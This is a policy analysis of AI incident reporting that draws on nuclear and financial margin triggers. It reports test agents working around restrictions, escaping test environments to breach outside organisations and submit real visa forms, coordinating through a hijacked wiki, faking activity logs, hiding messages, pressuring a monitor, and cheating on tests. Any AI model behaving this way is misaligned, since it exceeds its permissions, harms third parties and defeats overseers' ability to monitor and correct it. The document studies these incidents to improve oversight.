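The visa applications came from a test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. A State Department official says in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* that this happened once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic itself told the department about them, but it is unclear when the company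 noticed the first one. If it had noticed in May and corrected the test, it would probably have prevented the 19 applications in August.

Anthropic found its most serious incidents only by reviewing past test runs. Hardwareluxx reports that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own runs and identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments, which should have been closed, connected to the internet. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

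In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress ask whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a security firm involved in the tests, saw unusual activity before 23 July. They also ask who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. They had asked Anthropic the first question on 10 August, and they write that its reply did not address it. A reporting rule might have helped if someone saw the traffic and said nothing, but Anthropic would have had nothing to report if nobody was reading the logs.

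Sometimes an outside tester discovers an incident before the developer or the victim does. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, revealed that agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. An earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. The reporting laws described in the previous section bind developers, so they don't require outside testers to report incidents they discover.

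### Incidents that developers knew about

In Australia, OpenAI was late both to notice an incident and to report it. One of its agents got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the company learned of it in August. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI then waited a month to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

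A reporting rule could have prevented most of that month's delay. Under a deadline like New York's, which starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, OpenAI could not have waited for its investigators to finish. A rule that names the receiving office would also have kept the report out of a general inbox. Neither rule would have shortened the roughly two months before August when OpenAI did not know about the incident.

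OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and chose not to disclose it, Reuters reported. The agents used the wiki to pass messages to one another for two months in the spring, producing roughly 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after the Reuters report. TNW reports that outside researchers discovered the takeover and that none of the monitoring in place had caught it, but also that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the company said anything. Both could be true if someone outside the company alerted it first. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the European Commission, which will not say when it received the report.

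OpenAI's explanation, given in a Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026), was that the wiki activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. If reports are meant to show whether a safety margin is shrinking, the regulator needs to hear about repeats, because a second and third case may be the start of a trend. The resemblance might be a reasonable ground for silence if reports exist only to announce new kinds of event.

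Other disclosures depended on outsiders. OpenAI acknowledged a recent intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties reported it publicly. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Why California did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach

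At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena also conclude that the breach probably falls outside the definition, though they are less certain than the officials. Because it caused no injuries or enormous damage, the breach could qualify only under the deception clause. They see some doubt about each of that clause's conditions, which are the deception itself, the exclusion for evaluations, and the increase in catastrophic risk.

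When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR has since reported that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they were deceptive. The exclusion for evaluations arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, did not plan for an attack on a real company.

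That leaves catastrophic risk, which they consider the hardest part to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties the law describes. Someone who wanted a report could answer that METR found about 700 agents joining a coordinated attack nobody had ordered, which shows what a more capable group might do. But a developer could reasonably reply that most improvements in AI make a future catastrophe somewhat more likely, and that the legislature cannot have wanted a report of each one.

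Snow gave his judgement more than two weeks before METR published its findings. The evidence that the agents had faked their logs came from an investigation that OpenAI chose to permit, and SB 53 gave the state no right to demand one. Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a developer or regulator often needs a detailed account before it can tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public, but under these laws the duty to provide any account depends on the answer.

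State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, which might have given the state another way to learn about weak test environments, but Wiener has an obvious interest in defending it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, raised a more basic problem at the August hearing: "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

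### Whether the EU AI Act required one

In Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether the breach was reportable depends on how serious the harm was and whether the Act applies to a model still in testing.

Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach caused any of the harms that make an incident "serious" under the Act. The case for reporting is stronger under the Commission's non-binding guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

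It is harder to say whether the Act covers testing. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it had never released. Hardwareluxx reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, although not tests under real-world conditions, and that experts therefore think it does not apply here. A Commission official disagrees in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

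On the official's reading, whether the Act applies depends partly on where an escaped agent goes. Anthropic's false tip went to Philadelphia and its visa applications to Washington, so neither had an obvious effect on the European market. If an unreleased model escaped and attacked only American companies, its developer might not have to report anything to the AI Office, even if the model's next version could just as easily attack European ones.

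The seriousness test would exclude other cases. The wiki was in German, but the agents stole nothing from it and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. TNW points out that such a case has no obvious reporting deadline under the Code. OpenAI filed a report anyway, though neither the company nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. These gaps support the second half of Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion, whether or not the first half is right.

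The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. It considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts insufficient and sent both companies requests for information in October. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter expect formal proceedings around the turn of the year. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, an argument that would not depend on whether OpenAI had to file an incident report. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent questions and was assessing the replies.

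### Would a margin trigger have fired sooner?

Suppose OpenAI had agreed that its test agents must never tamper with an outside organisation's systems. The indicator might be the share of test runs in which an agent makes an unauthorised connection to the internet, and OpenAI might have promised to report if that share rose above one in 10,000 (a number invented for illustration). It would then have to report a breach whether or not anyone had been harmed or an agent had been deceptive.

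OpenAI had some signs that could have counted toward such a rule. It detected the irregular activity in May, about two months before the breach. The agents on the wiki were already exchanging messages through an outside website in the spring, and the agents in the July breach used an unauthorised message board that about 1,200 of them found. OpenAI has also disclosed earlier cases in which models communicated through software repositories or websites. If the May activity included unauthorised connections, and these were frequent enough to pass the reporting level, the trigger would have fired well before July. The public record doesn't establish either condition. It is also unclear whether OpenAI learned of the wiki before or after the Hugging Face breach.

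Cheating on tests would have been a noisier indicator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in effect cheating on a hacking test, but METR had reported a few months before the breach that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If models cheat that often, a trigger based on cheating would produce constant reports, few of which would concern a model about to attack another company. The indicator would have to distinguish a model that takes a shortcut inside the test from one that tries to leave it.

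Tracking the rate of breaches would have given Anthropic little warning. Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000, far below the reporting level in the example. A level low enough to catch them would require Anthropic to report almost every breach, so the rule would work like an event trigger. When an act is rare and serious, a duty to report each near miss makes more sense than waiting for a rate to rise.

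The condition of the test environments would have been a better indicator, because it does not depend on how a model behaves. Anthropic's environments should have been closed to the internet but were not, so a routine check could have found the open connection before any model used it. If Anthropic had checked every environment each week and promised to report when more than, say, 1% failed, a report might have been due as early as April, depending on how many environments had the fault.

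According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed in October to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The model that found the real visa form when the practice copy failed is a clear example. Anthropic could also track this pattern by giving each new model tasks that it cannot complete and counting how often the model works around a restriction. A rising rate would be a warning even if every attempt took place inside a closed test.

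None of these triggers would have worked unless the developer had taken the measurements. A company that doesn't read its network logs will report no unauthorised connections, so its safety margin will look large. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. A margin trigger therefore needs a measurement schedule as well as a reporting level, so that the regulator can at least see when a measurement is missing.

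### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, less than two weeks after confirming the wiki episode, OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. According to The Standard, employees can flag possible cases, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate them and decide whether to make them public. OpenAI says the process should speed up reporting even when nobody has fully explained the behaviour. This addresses the mistake it admitted to in Australia, where it waited for an investigation to end.

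The company released six reports with the framework. The earliest case dated from October 2025, so at least one case had gone undisclosed for about eleven months. In some cases, models had hidden their mistakes from users or inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. In another, an unreleased model passed on unauthorised instructions during training, telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating.

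Some of these reports describe behaviour that harmed nobody, which SB 53 would be unlikely to cover, so the framework goes beyond the law. But OpenAI still reports individual events, and its own staff decide which ones the public sees. The company rightly cautioned that the six reports are not comprehensive and should not be taken as evidence of how often its models misbehave. A regulator could therefore read all six without learning whether the problem was getting worse. To judge that, it would need to know how many runs OpenAI had examined and how many of them showed the behaviour.

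### GovAI's recommendations

Two days later GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in tests, so this would remove much of the doubt about whether such cases must be reported. It would probably have covered the visa applications, which Hoefer thinks resemble the "control incidents" in October's federal guidance.

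Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was voluntary and left important questions open, partly because OpenAI chose which days the investigators could examine. GovAI notes that the EU's rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers, so they would not have changed this. Under the brief's proposals, developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they had done so, and other companies would learn from the results.

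Among other recommendations, Kara asks policymakers to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require more reliable attribution so that investigators can tell whose agent did something. Both would have mattered in 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Anthropic could search 140,000 past runs only because it had kept records of them. Preserved logs are less useful if agents can alter them, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had done so. A preservation rule would therefore have to cover records that the agents cannot reach.

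The brief also proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Its recommendations would reveal many more incidents and near misses, but none sets a threshold at which a developer must report a rise in their frequency. A regulator that received reports of every near miss could work out the trend, provided it also knew how many tests each company had run.

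## How do nuclear power and finance require reports before a limit is reached?

Reactor operators, stockbrokers and insurers must report certain problems while still within their limits. A US reactor operator must tell its regulator when corrections to a safety calculation add up to more than 50°F, even if the calculated temperature is still far below the limit. A US broker must give notice when its capital falls below 120% of the legal minimum. An insurer in the European Union must do so when it risks missing its capital requirement within the next three months.

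| Rule | Indicator | Limit | What requires a report | Reporting clock | Recipient | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.46 (US reactors) | Calculated peak temperature of the fuel cladding in an accident | 2,200°F | Corrections to the calculation totalling more than 50°F, with minus signs ignored | 30 days | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A schedule for a new analysis or other action; possible restrictions on operation |
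| SEC Rule 17a-11 (US brokers) | Net capital | The firm's required minimum | Net capital below 120% of the minimum | 24 hours | SEC and the firm's examining authority | Closer supervision; possible curbs on business |
| Solvency II, Article 138 (EU insurers) | Funds that count towards the Solvency Capital Requirement | 100% of the requirement | A breach, or a risk of one within three months | Immediately | National supervisor | Early supervision; after a breach, a recovery plan within two months |
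| Solvency II, Article 139 (EU insurers) | Funds that count towards the lower Minimum Capital Requirement | 100% of the requirement | A breach, or a risk of one within three months | Immediately | National supervisor | After a breach, a finance scheme within one month |

Two other financial triggers, for US banks and money-market funds, performed badly in a crisis. The bank trigger relied on a number that fell too late, and the money-market trigger gave investors a reason to withdraw their money faster.

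### The temperature of a reactor's fuel

The fuel in most reactors sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, the cladding can get hot enough to oxidise, turn brittle and possibly break apart. Emergency pumps are supposed to cool the core before that happens. Operators can't test this by breaking pipes in a working plant, so they calculate how hot the cladding would get in the worst accident of this kind. The calculated peak temperature is the indicator, and the limit is 2,200°F (about 1,204°C).

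The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets this limit in section 50.46 of its regulations. The federal government's online edition, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, gives the text in force in July 2026. The operator must use an acceptable calculation method, which can either aim to be realistic or have features that the NRC prescribes in an appendix. If the method aims to be realistic, the operator must also estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits.

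Engineers regularly find errors in these calculations or improve them, and the operator's duty to report depends on the effect:

- Any change or error that affects the calculated temperature goes into a report at least once a year.
- A "significant" change or error requires a report within 30 days, with a proposed schedule for a new analysis or other action to show compliance. It is significant if it moves the temperature by more than 50°F, or if the accumulated changes add up to more than 50°F when each counts as a positive number.
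- If a correction puts the result above 2,200°F, or outside one of the rule's other safety criteria, the operator has a reportable event and must propose immediate steps to comply.

Suppose a plant's accepted calculation gives 2,000°F. Its engineers find an error that made the result 30°F too low, and later another that made it 25°F too high. The corrected temperature is 2,005°F, a net change of 5°F, and the plant still has a safety margin of 195°F. But the rule adds the sizes of the two errors, regardless of their direction. The total is 55°F, so the operator must report within 30 days.

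A report may be due even when the margin has grown. If the engineers had found a single error that made the result 60°F too high, the corrected temperature would be 1,940°F and the margin 260°F. The operator would still have to report the error within 30 days.

### Why corrections that cancel out still count

The NRC gave its reasons when it added these reporting duties in 1988, and it repeats them in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of rules it proposed in July 2026. A significant change or error raises doubts about the whole calculation method. Even a minor one means the operator is no longer using exactly what the NRC reviewed and accepted. Errors can also arise when an operator applies a method to conditions that nobody considered during the review.

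The plant in the example has a margin of 195°F only if its calculation is right, and its engineers have just found two mistakes in it. These mistakes offset each other, but the next one may not. If the rule added the corrections with their signs, a calculation with many large errors could look as reliable as one with none. The bridge owner would have the same problem with a faulty scale. If a technician found one fault that subtracted 3 tonnes from each lorry's weight and another that added 3 tonnes, the latest reading would still be 31 tonnes, but the highways authority would have good reason to ask for a new scale.

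Offsetting makes more sense for changes to the plant itself, because a better pump can make up for a weaker valve. Under the 2026 proposal, an operator could combine some changes that raise the risk of an accident with others that lower it, and the NRC would judge the total. The NRC would still insist on reviewing such combinations, because the total can look good even when one change adds a large new risk.

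The 50°F test does not depend on how much margin a plant has left. If a plant's calculated temperature is 2,150°F and one correction adds 45°F, the result is 2,195°F, only 5°F below the limit. Under section 50.46, that correction could wait for the annual report. The test responds to doubts about the margin rather than to its size, so it is not quite a margin trigger as defined earlier. A regulator who wanted to know about both would need a second rule, such as a duty to report any result above 2,100°F.

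A report under the 50°F test does not shut the reactor down. In most cases the operator and the NRC agree on when to redo the analysis. The NRC's director of reactor regulation may restrict operation if the calculation falls short of the required standard. According to the agency, a faulty method means that nobody can rely on the analysis to prove the cooling system is adequate, though the system may still be adequate.

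### The NRC's proposed changes

The NRC is rewriting many of its rules under an executive order of May 2025, and its July package would create an optional alternative to section 50.46. The agency published the package in the Federal Register on 16 July and took comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, gave 23 November 2026 as the date for the final version. By July the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review it around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October the agency completed its first major change to the reactor rules under the order. That change concerned a different subject, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE,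 DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, so the 30-day deadline remains in force.

Operators who chose the new option would have 60 days from discovery to report a significant change or error. The current text gives operators 30 days but doesn't say when that period starts. The NRC justifies the longer deadline on the grounds that it would match the one for written reports of events at plants, that it might make the reports more accurate, and that many of the accidents that set the highest calculated temperature are very unlikely.

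The NRC proposes to keep the 50°F test and add a second test for changes in calculated oxidation. Some errors affect how long the cladding stays hot but barely change its peak temperature. If the cladding would spend five minutes near 1,900°F instead of three, for example, it would oxidise more, but the change in peak temperature could be close to zero. The reporting level for oxidation would be 1 percentage point, which corresponds roughly to a change of 50°F in a typical analysis. For accidents involving the largest pipe breaks, which the new option would treat as less likely, operators could propose their own definition of a significant change.

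In 1987, some commenters on the rules wanted the NRC to relax or abolish these reports, and others asked for the same more than 20 years later. The NRC has kept most of the reporting requirements, partly because it thinks the alternative would be more burdensome. Without the reports, an operator might need a formal licence amendment to correct an error, instead of making minor corrections and telling the regulator afterwards.

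### Brokers and the 120% level

Rule 17a-11 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, is a full margin trigger because it requires firms to report before they reach a limit. The SEC's *Supporting Statement 17a-11 Proposal* recounts that the agency adopted the rule after an operational crisis in the securities industry between 1967 and 1970. Each firm must hold a minimum amount of net capital, which is roughly the money it could raise quickly after paying what it owes. If a calculation shows that a firm has less than 120% of its required minimum, it must give notice within 24 hours, according to FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-11 and Related Interpretations*.

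A broker with a minimum of $250,000 must give notice when its capital falls below $300,000. At $290,000 it has broken no capital rule and can still pay its customers. If its capital then falls below $250,000, the deadline is shorter. The broker must give notice the same day and state both the required amount and the amount it has, according to LegalFix's *Notification provisions for brokers and dealers*.

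The SEC lets some firms calculate their minimum in other ways and sets an early reporting level for each method. Under one method, a firm's debts may not exceed 1,500% of its net capital, and it must give notice at 1,200%. FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, sets a further level of 1,000% for some firms in its rule *Regulatory Notification and Business Curtailment*. As the title indicates, a firm that gets into difficulty under this rule may have to limit its business. Regulators thus learn of the problem well before the firm reaches 1,500%, and may also restrict the firm before then.

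The broker's rule also covers a firm that stops measuring. According to the text reproduced by Chan Robles, a broker that fails to keep its required financial records up to date must give notice of the failure the same day. Without a similar rule, a trigger for AI developers would have a gap when network logs went unread.

The same text also requires notice when a model may be failing. Some derivatives dealers use a statistical model to estimate how much they could lose in a day. The estimate is set so that the actual loss should exceed it on only one trading day in a hundred. Each day with a larger loss counts as an "exception", and the dealer must give notice of the fourth exception in any 250 business days and of each one after that.

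An accurate model would produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. If bad days occur independently, it would still produce four or more about 24% of the time. The fourth exception is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong, and the SEC receives a fair number of notices about accurate models. That is tolerable because a notice is a small burden and the regulator can look more closely before it acts, but four exceptions would be a poor reason to close the firm.

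### Insurers and the next three months

The EU's Solvency II directive requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, an amount called its Solvency Capital Requirement. Article 138, in *Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, requires the insurer to inform its supervisor immediately if it no longer meets the requirement "or where there is a risk of non-compliance in the following three months".

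An insurer that holds 115% of its requirement and is losing 6 percentage points a month will hold 97% in three months, so it should tell its supervisor now. Another insurer that has held a steady 105% for years and expects no change may have nothing to report, although its margin is only a third as large. A fixed reporting level of 110% would require a report from the stable insurer but not yet from the one heading for a breach.

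Article 138 has the disadvantage of depending on a forecast, and it does not state how large the risk of a breach must be. Managers who expect markets to recover could decide in good faith that they have no risk to report. The broker with $290,000 has no such discretion, because it only has to compare two numbers.

An insurer that breaches the requirement has two months to submit a realistic recovery plan. The supervisor must require it to take the measures needed to restore its capital within six months, according to Better Regulation's copy of the article. The directive also sets a lower floor, the Minimum Capital Requirement. EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Minimum Capital Requirement* applies the same three-month warning to this floor but gives the insurer only one month to submit a plan and three to restore its capital. A later EIOPA statement says supervisors "may and should" start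 to act before an insurer falls below 100%, at the latest when they see a risk of a breach within three months.

Insurers need reliable figures to forecast a breach. *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires them to calculate their capital requirement at least once a year and to monitor both it and their capital continuously. Some insurers calculate the requirement with their own model, which the supervisor must first approve. If the model stops meeting the standards, the insurer must promptly present a plan to fix it or show that the effect is immaterial. According to EIOPA, an insurer that fails to carry out the plan may have to return to the directive's standard formula. The supervisor can therefore use the standard formula if it rejects an insurer's model.

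### Banks whose capital fell too late

The indicator used to trigger action at US banks has lagged behind the danger. In 1991, after a wave of bank failures, Congress created prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital ratios, which compare a bank's own funds with its assets. As a bank drops through the lower categories, it must submit a plan to restore its capital, accept limits on its growth and, in the lowest category, normally face closure within 90 days. Congress wanted regulators to act early enough to protect the deposit insurance fund.

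The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results of prompt corrective action in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011). Regulators' use of the system grew tenfold during the financial crisis. Yet every bank that entered it because of falling capital and then failed after 2007 cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never entered the system.

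The GAO explained that capital tends to fall after other signs of trouble have appeared. A bank's capital shrinks only when the bank records a loss, which may be long after it made the bad loan. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $10 million in capital. Many of its loans are to property developers who are running out of money but have not yet missed a payment, so its ratio of capital to assets is still 10%. When the developers default and the bank writes off $7 million, it has $3 million of capital against $93 million of assets. The ratio drops to 3.2% in one step, and a trigger at 4% brings in the regulator when little capital is left.

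The comparison of losses covers only banks that failed, so it misses any banks that raised money to stay out of the lower categories and survived. Regulators and most of the others the GAO consulted thought the system encouraged banks to do this and made closures more orderly. The GAO asked regulators to consider additional triggers tied to specific unsafe banking practices, which can be visible before any loss.

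The same problem occurred at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, but it could leave most of those losses out of its official capital. Its capital ratios were still in the top category when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and it failed the next morning.

### Money-market funds and a public threshold

A money-market fund invests in short-term debt and lets its investors withdraw at short notice, so many companies use one almost like a bank account. "Prime" funds hold debt issued by banks and businesses, which can be hard to sell in a crisis. From 2016, SEC rules required each fund to publish every day the share of its portfolio that it could turn into cash within a week, known as its weekly liquid assets. If that share fell below 30%, the fund's board could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2% or stop withdrawals for up to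 ten business days.

These powers were supposed to slow a run, but they also gave investors a reason to leave before the fund reached 30%. For example, a fund with $1 billion in assets, of which $340 million is liquid, would publish a figure of 34%. If some investors worried that the board might soon lock them in and withdrew $60 million, or 6% of the fund, the fund would pay them out of its liquid assets. It would then have $280 million of liquid assets out of $940 million, or 29.8%, so the investors who feared the threshold would have pushed the fund below it.

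In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in prime funds sold to institutions, roughly $100 billion, in two weeks. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021), Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou found that money left faster from funds whose liquid assets were closer to the 30% threshold for restrictions. They concluded that the possibility of restrictions had made the run worse, even though no fund had imposed a fee or stopped withdrawals. The outflows eased after the Federal Reserve offered loans to banks that bought assets from the funds.

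Some investors might have left a fund that was short of liquid assets under any rules, because such a fund is in a weaker position. But the SEC accepted that linking restrictions to the level of liquid assets had done harm, and it removed the link in July 2023. Funds can no longer suspend withdrawals merely because their liquid assets fall below a set level. Prime funds for institutions must instead charge a fee when net withdrawals in a day exceed 5% of assets, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. The SEC also raised the required share of weekly liquid assets to 50%.

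The 2023 rules still contain a reporting trigger. A fund must notify the SEC within one business day if its weekly liquid assets fall below 25%, half the new minimum, and it must still publish the figure daily. The SEC evidently did not blame publication alone for the run. The old threshold was dangerous because investors could see a fund approaching it and because those who stayed past it might be unable to withdraw their money.

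### What AI developers could borrow

An AI developer could apply the 50°F rule, with little change, to corrections to its safety tests. Suppose a better way of prompting a model raises its score on a test of weapons knowledge by 6 points, and removing faulty questions then lowers it by 5. The score has risen by only 1 point, but the corrections total 11 points, and a regulator would have reason to ask how much the test can be trusted. The nuclear case resembles AI more closely than the financial ones do, because a nuclear operator, like an AI developer, is estimating the result of an accident that has not happened.

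A duty like the broker's to report missing records would be just as useful, since a developer that missed a test would have to give notice. The insurer's three-month rule suits a technology that improves quickly, since a developer could report that it expected its next model to reach a limit even if its current one was well below it. The bank failures show the risk of relying only on an indicator that changes after the danger has grown, such as a count of confirmed injuries.

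The money-market run is a less exact guide to AI because nobody can withdraw deposits from a model. But investors, customers and rivals could react to a public alert, and the developer would know this when deciding how to test. The developer could send the first report to a regulator in confidence, without automatically triggering restrictions. This would avoid the combination of public reporting and linked restrictions that failed in 2020, but the public would depend on what the regulator did next.

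### What AI does not yet have

All of these rules depend on the regulator and the company agreeing on how to do the calculation. The NRC can define an error as a departure from an accepted method because one exists. Brokers use the SEC's formulas, and an insurer's own model needs approval. AI developers mostly design their own tests and often change them between models. A 50-point version of the 50°F rule would mean little if the developer could replace the test and start again from zero. The developer would first have to register a version of the test with someone outside the company.

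Nuclear power and finance also have settled indicators, which AI lacks for most of its dangers. A capital ratio or a cladding temperature means the same thing at every firm or plant that uses the rule. But a settled indicator can be incomplete. According to the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, its cooling criteria date from 1974, and it proposed revising them in 2014 because research had found new ways that cladding becomes brittle. Work on the revision began in 2003, and the NRC plans to publish the final rule in November 2027, according to the February schedule.

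A petition described by the NRC (2025) goes further and asks the agency to drop the limits on peak temperature and oxidation. It argues that these limits do not ensure that the core can easily be cooled when heavily used fuel breaks up and disperses, and proposes limiting the number of ruptured fuel rods instead. Whether or not the petition is right, AI regulators could not take 24 years to replace an indicator. They would need a rule written on the assumption that its tests will become outdated.

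Third, AI development lacks a supervisor that is already in place. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and examiners visit brokers and banks. They can check whether a report is accurate and notice when one is missing. California's emergency office, by contrast, could not demand an investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

A supervisor also needs people who can understand the reports. When an operator reports corrections of 55°F, NRC staff have to judge whether two errors that cancelled out were bad luck or a sign that the calculation no longer works. The NRC is losing staff faster than usual, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were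 "the very senior, most experienced folks".

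## Which safety margins in AI development can be measured?

Developers already measure, in some way, five safety margins that a reporting rule might use. The measurements of training compute and of the barriers that contain a model during testing are reliable enough for a law to require a report at a fixed number today. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards could support narrower duties. For the fifth margin, how far people can still follow what a model is doing, a regulator could currently only ask for information.

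| Indicator | Measurement | Possible limit | How often | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a capability threshold | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | The score that calls for stronger safeguards | Each major version of a model | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Strength of safeguards against misuse | Share of harmful requests that get through | A maximum share | After any change to the model or its filters | Outside testers with their own set of requests |
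| Human oversight of the model | Share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches | A minimum share | Each version, and during training | Testers who can read the model's full written reasoning |
| Containment | Number of independent barriers that pass inspection | A minimum number | Continuously | An inspector with access to the developer's systems |
| Training compute | Operations performed in training | The threshold in the law | Continuously during training | The data centre's owner, or an auditor with its records |

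### Distance from a capability threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for most of the dangers it covers, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI judges this partly with four written tests, each of which has an "indicative threshold". In most cases this is the score that would put a human expert in the top fifth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for Astra, the model the company released on 3 September:

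| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On that basis, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. The company is considering retiring two of those three tests because they may no longer distinguish between models. The thresholds also reflect what good scientists know, which is not necessarily the point at which a novice becomes dangerous. The threshold for unpublished protocols is based on only 12 experts, so a different 12 might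 have moved it by several points.

A margin remains at the Critical level, where a model could help experts develop a new kind of threat. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 against an indicative threshold of 0.60, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30. Two more gains of that size would eliminate the margin. On a test about a virus used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600, so the margin barely changed. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and expects to change them as it learns more.

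In cybersecurity, the margin ran out within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 3 September, it confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The August announcement is close to what a margin trigger would produce, but OpenAI made it voluntarily.

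Test scores would have been a poor basis for that announcement. OpenAI had retired both tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models had reached the top of the scale. On one of the replacements, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, and the company suspects that the model had learned about some of the security flaws during training. A perfect score cannot show how far a model has gone past the limit, or how close the previous model was to it.

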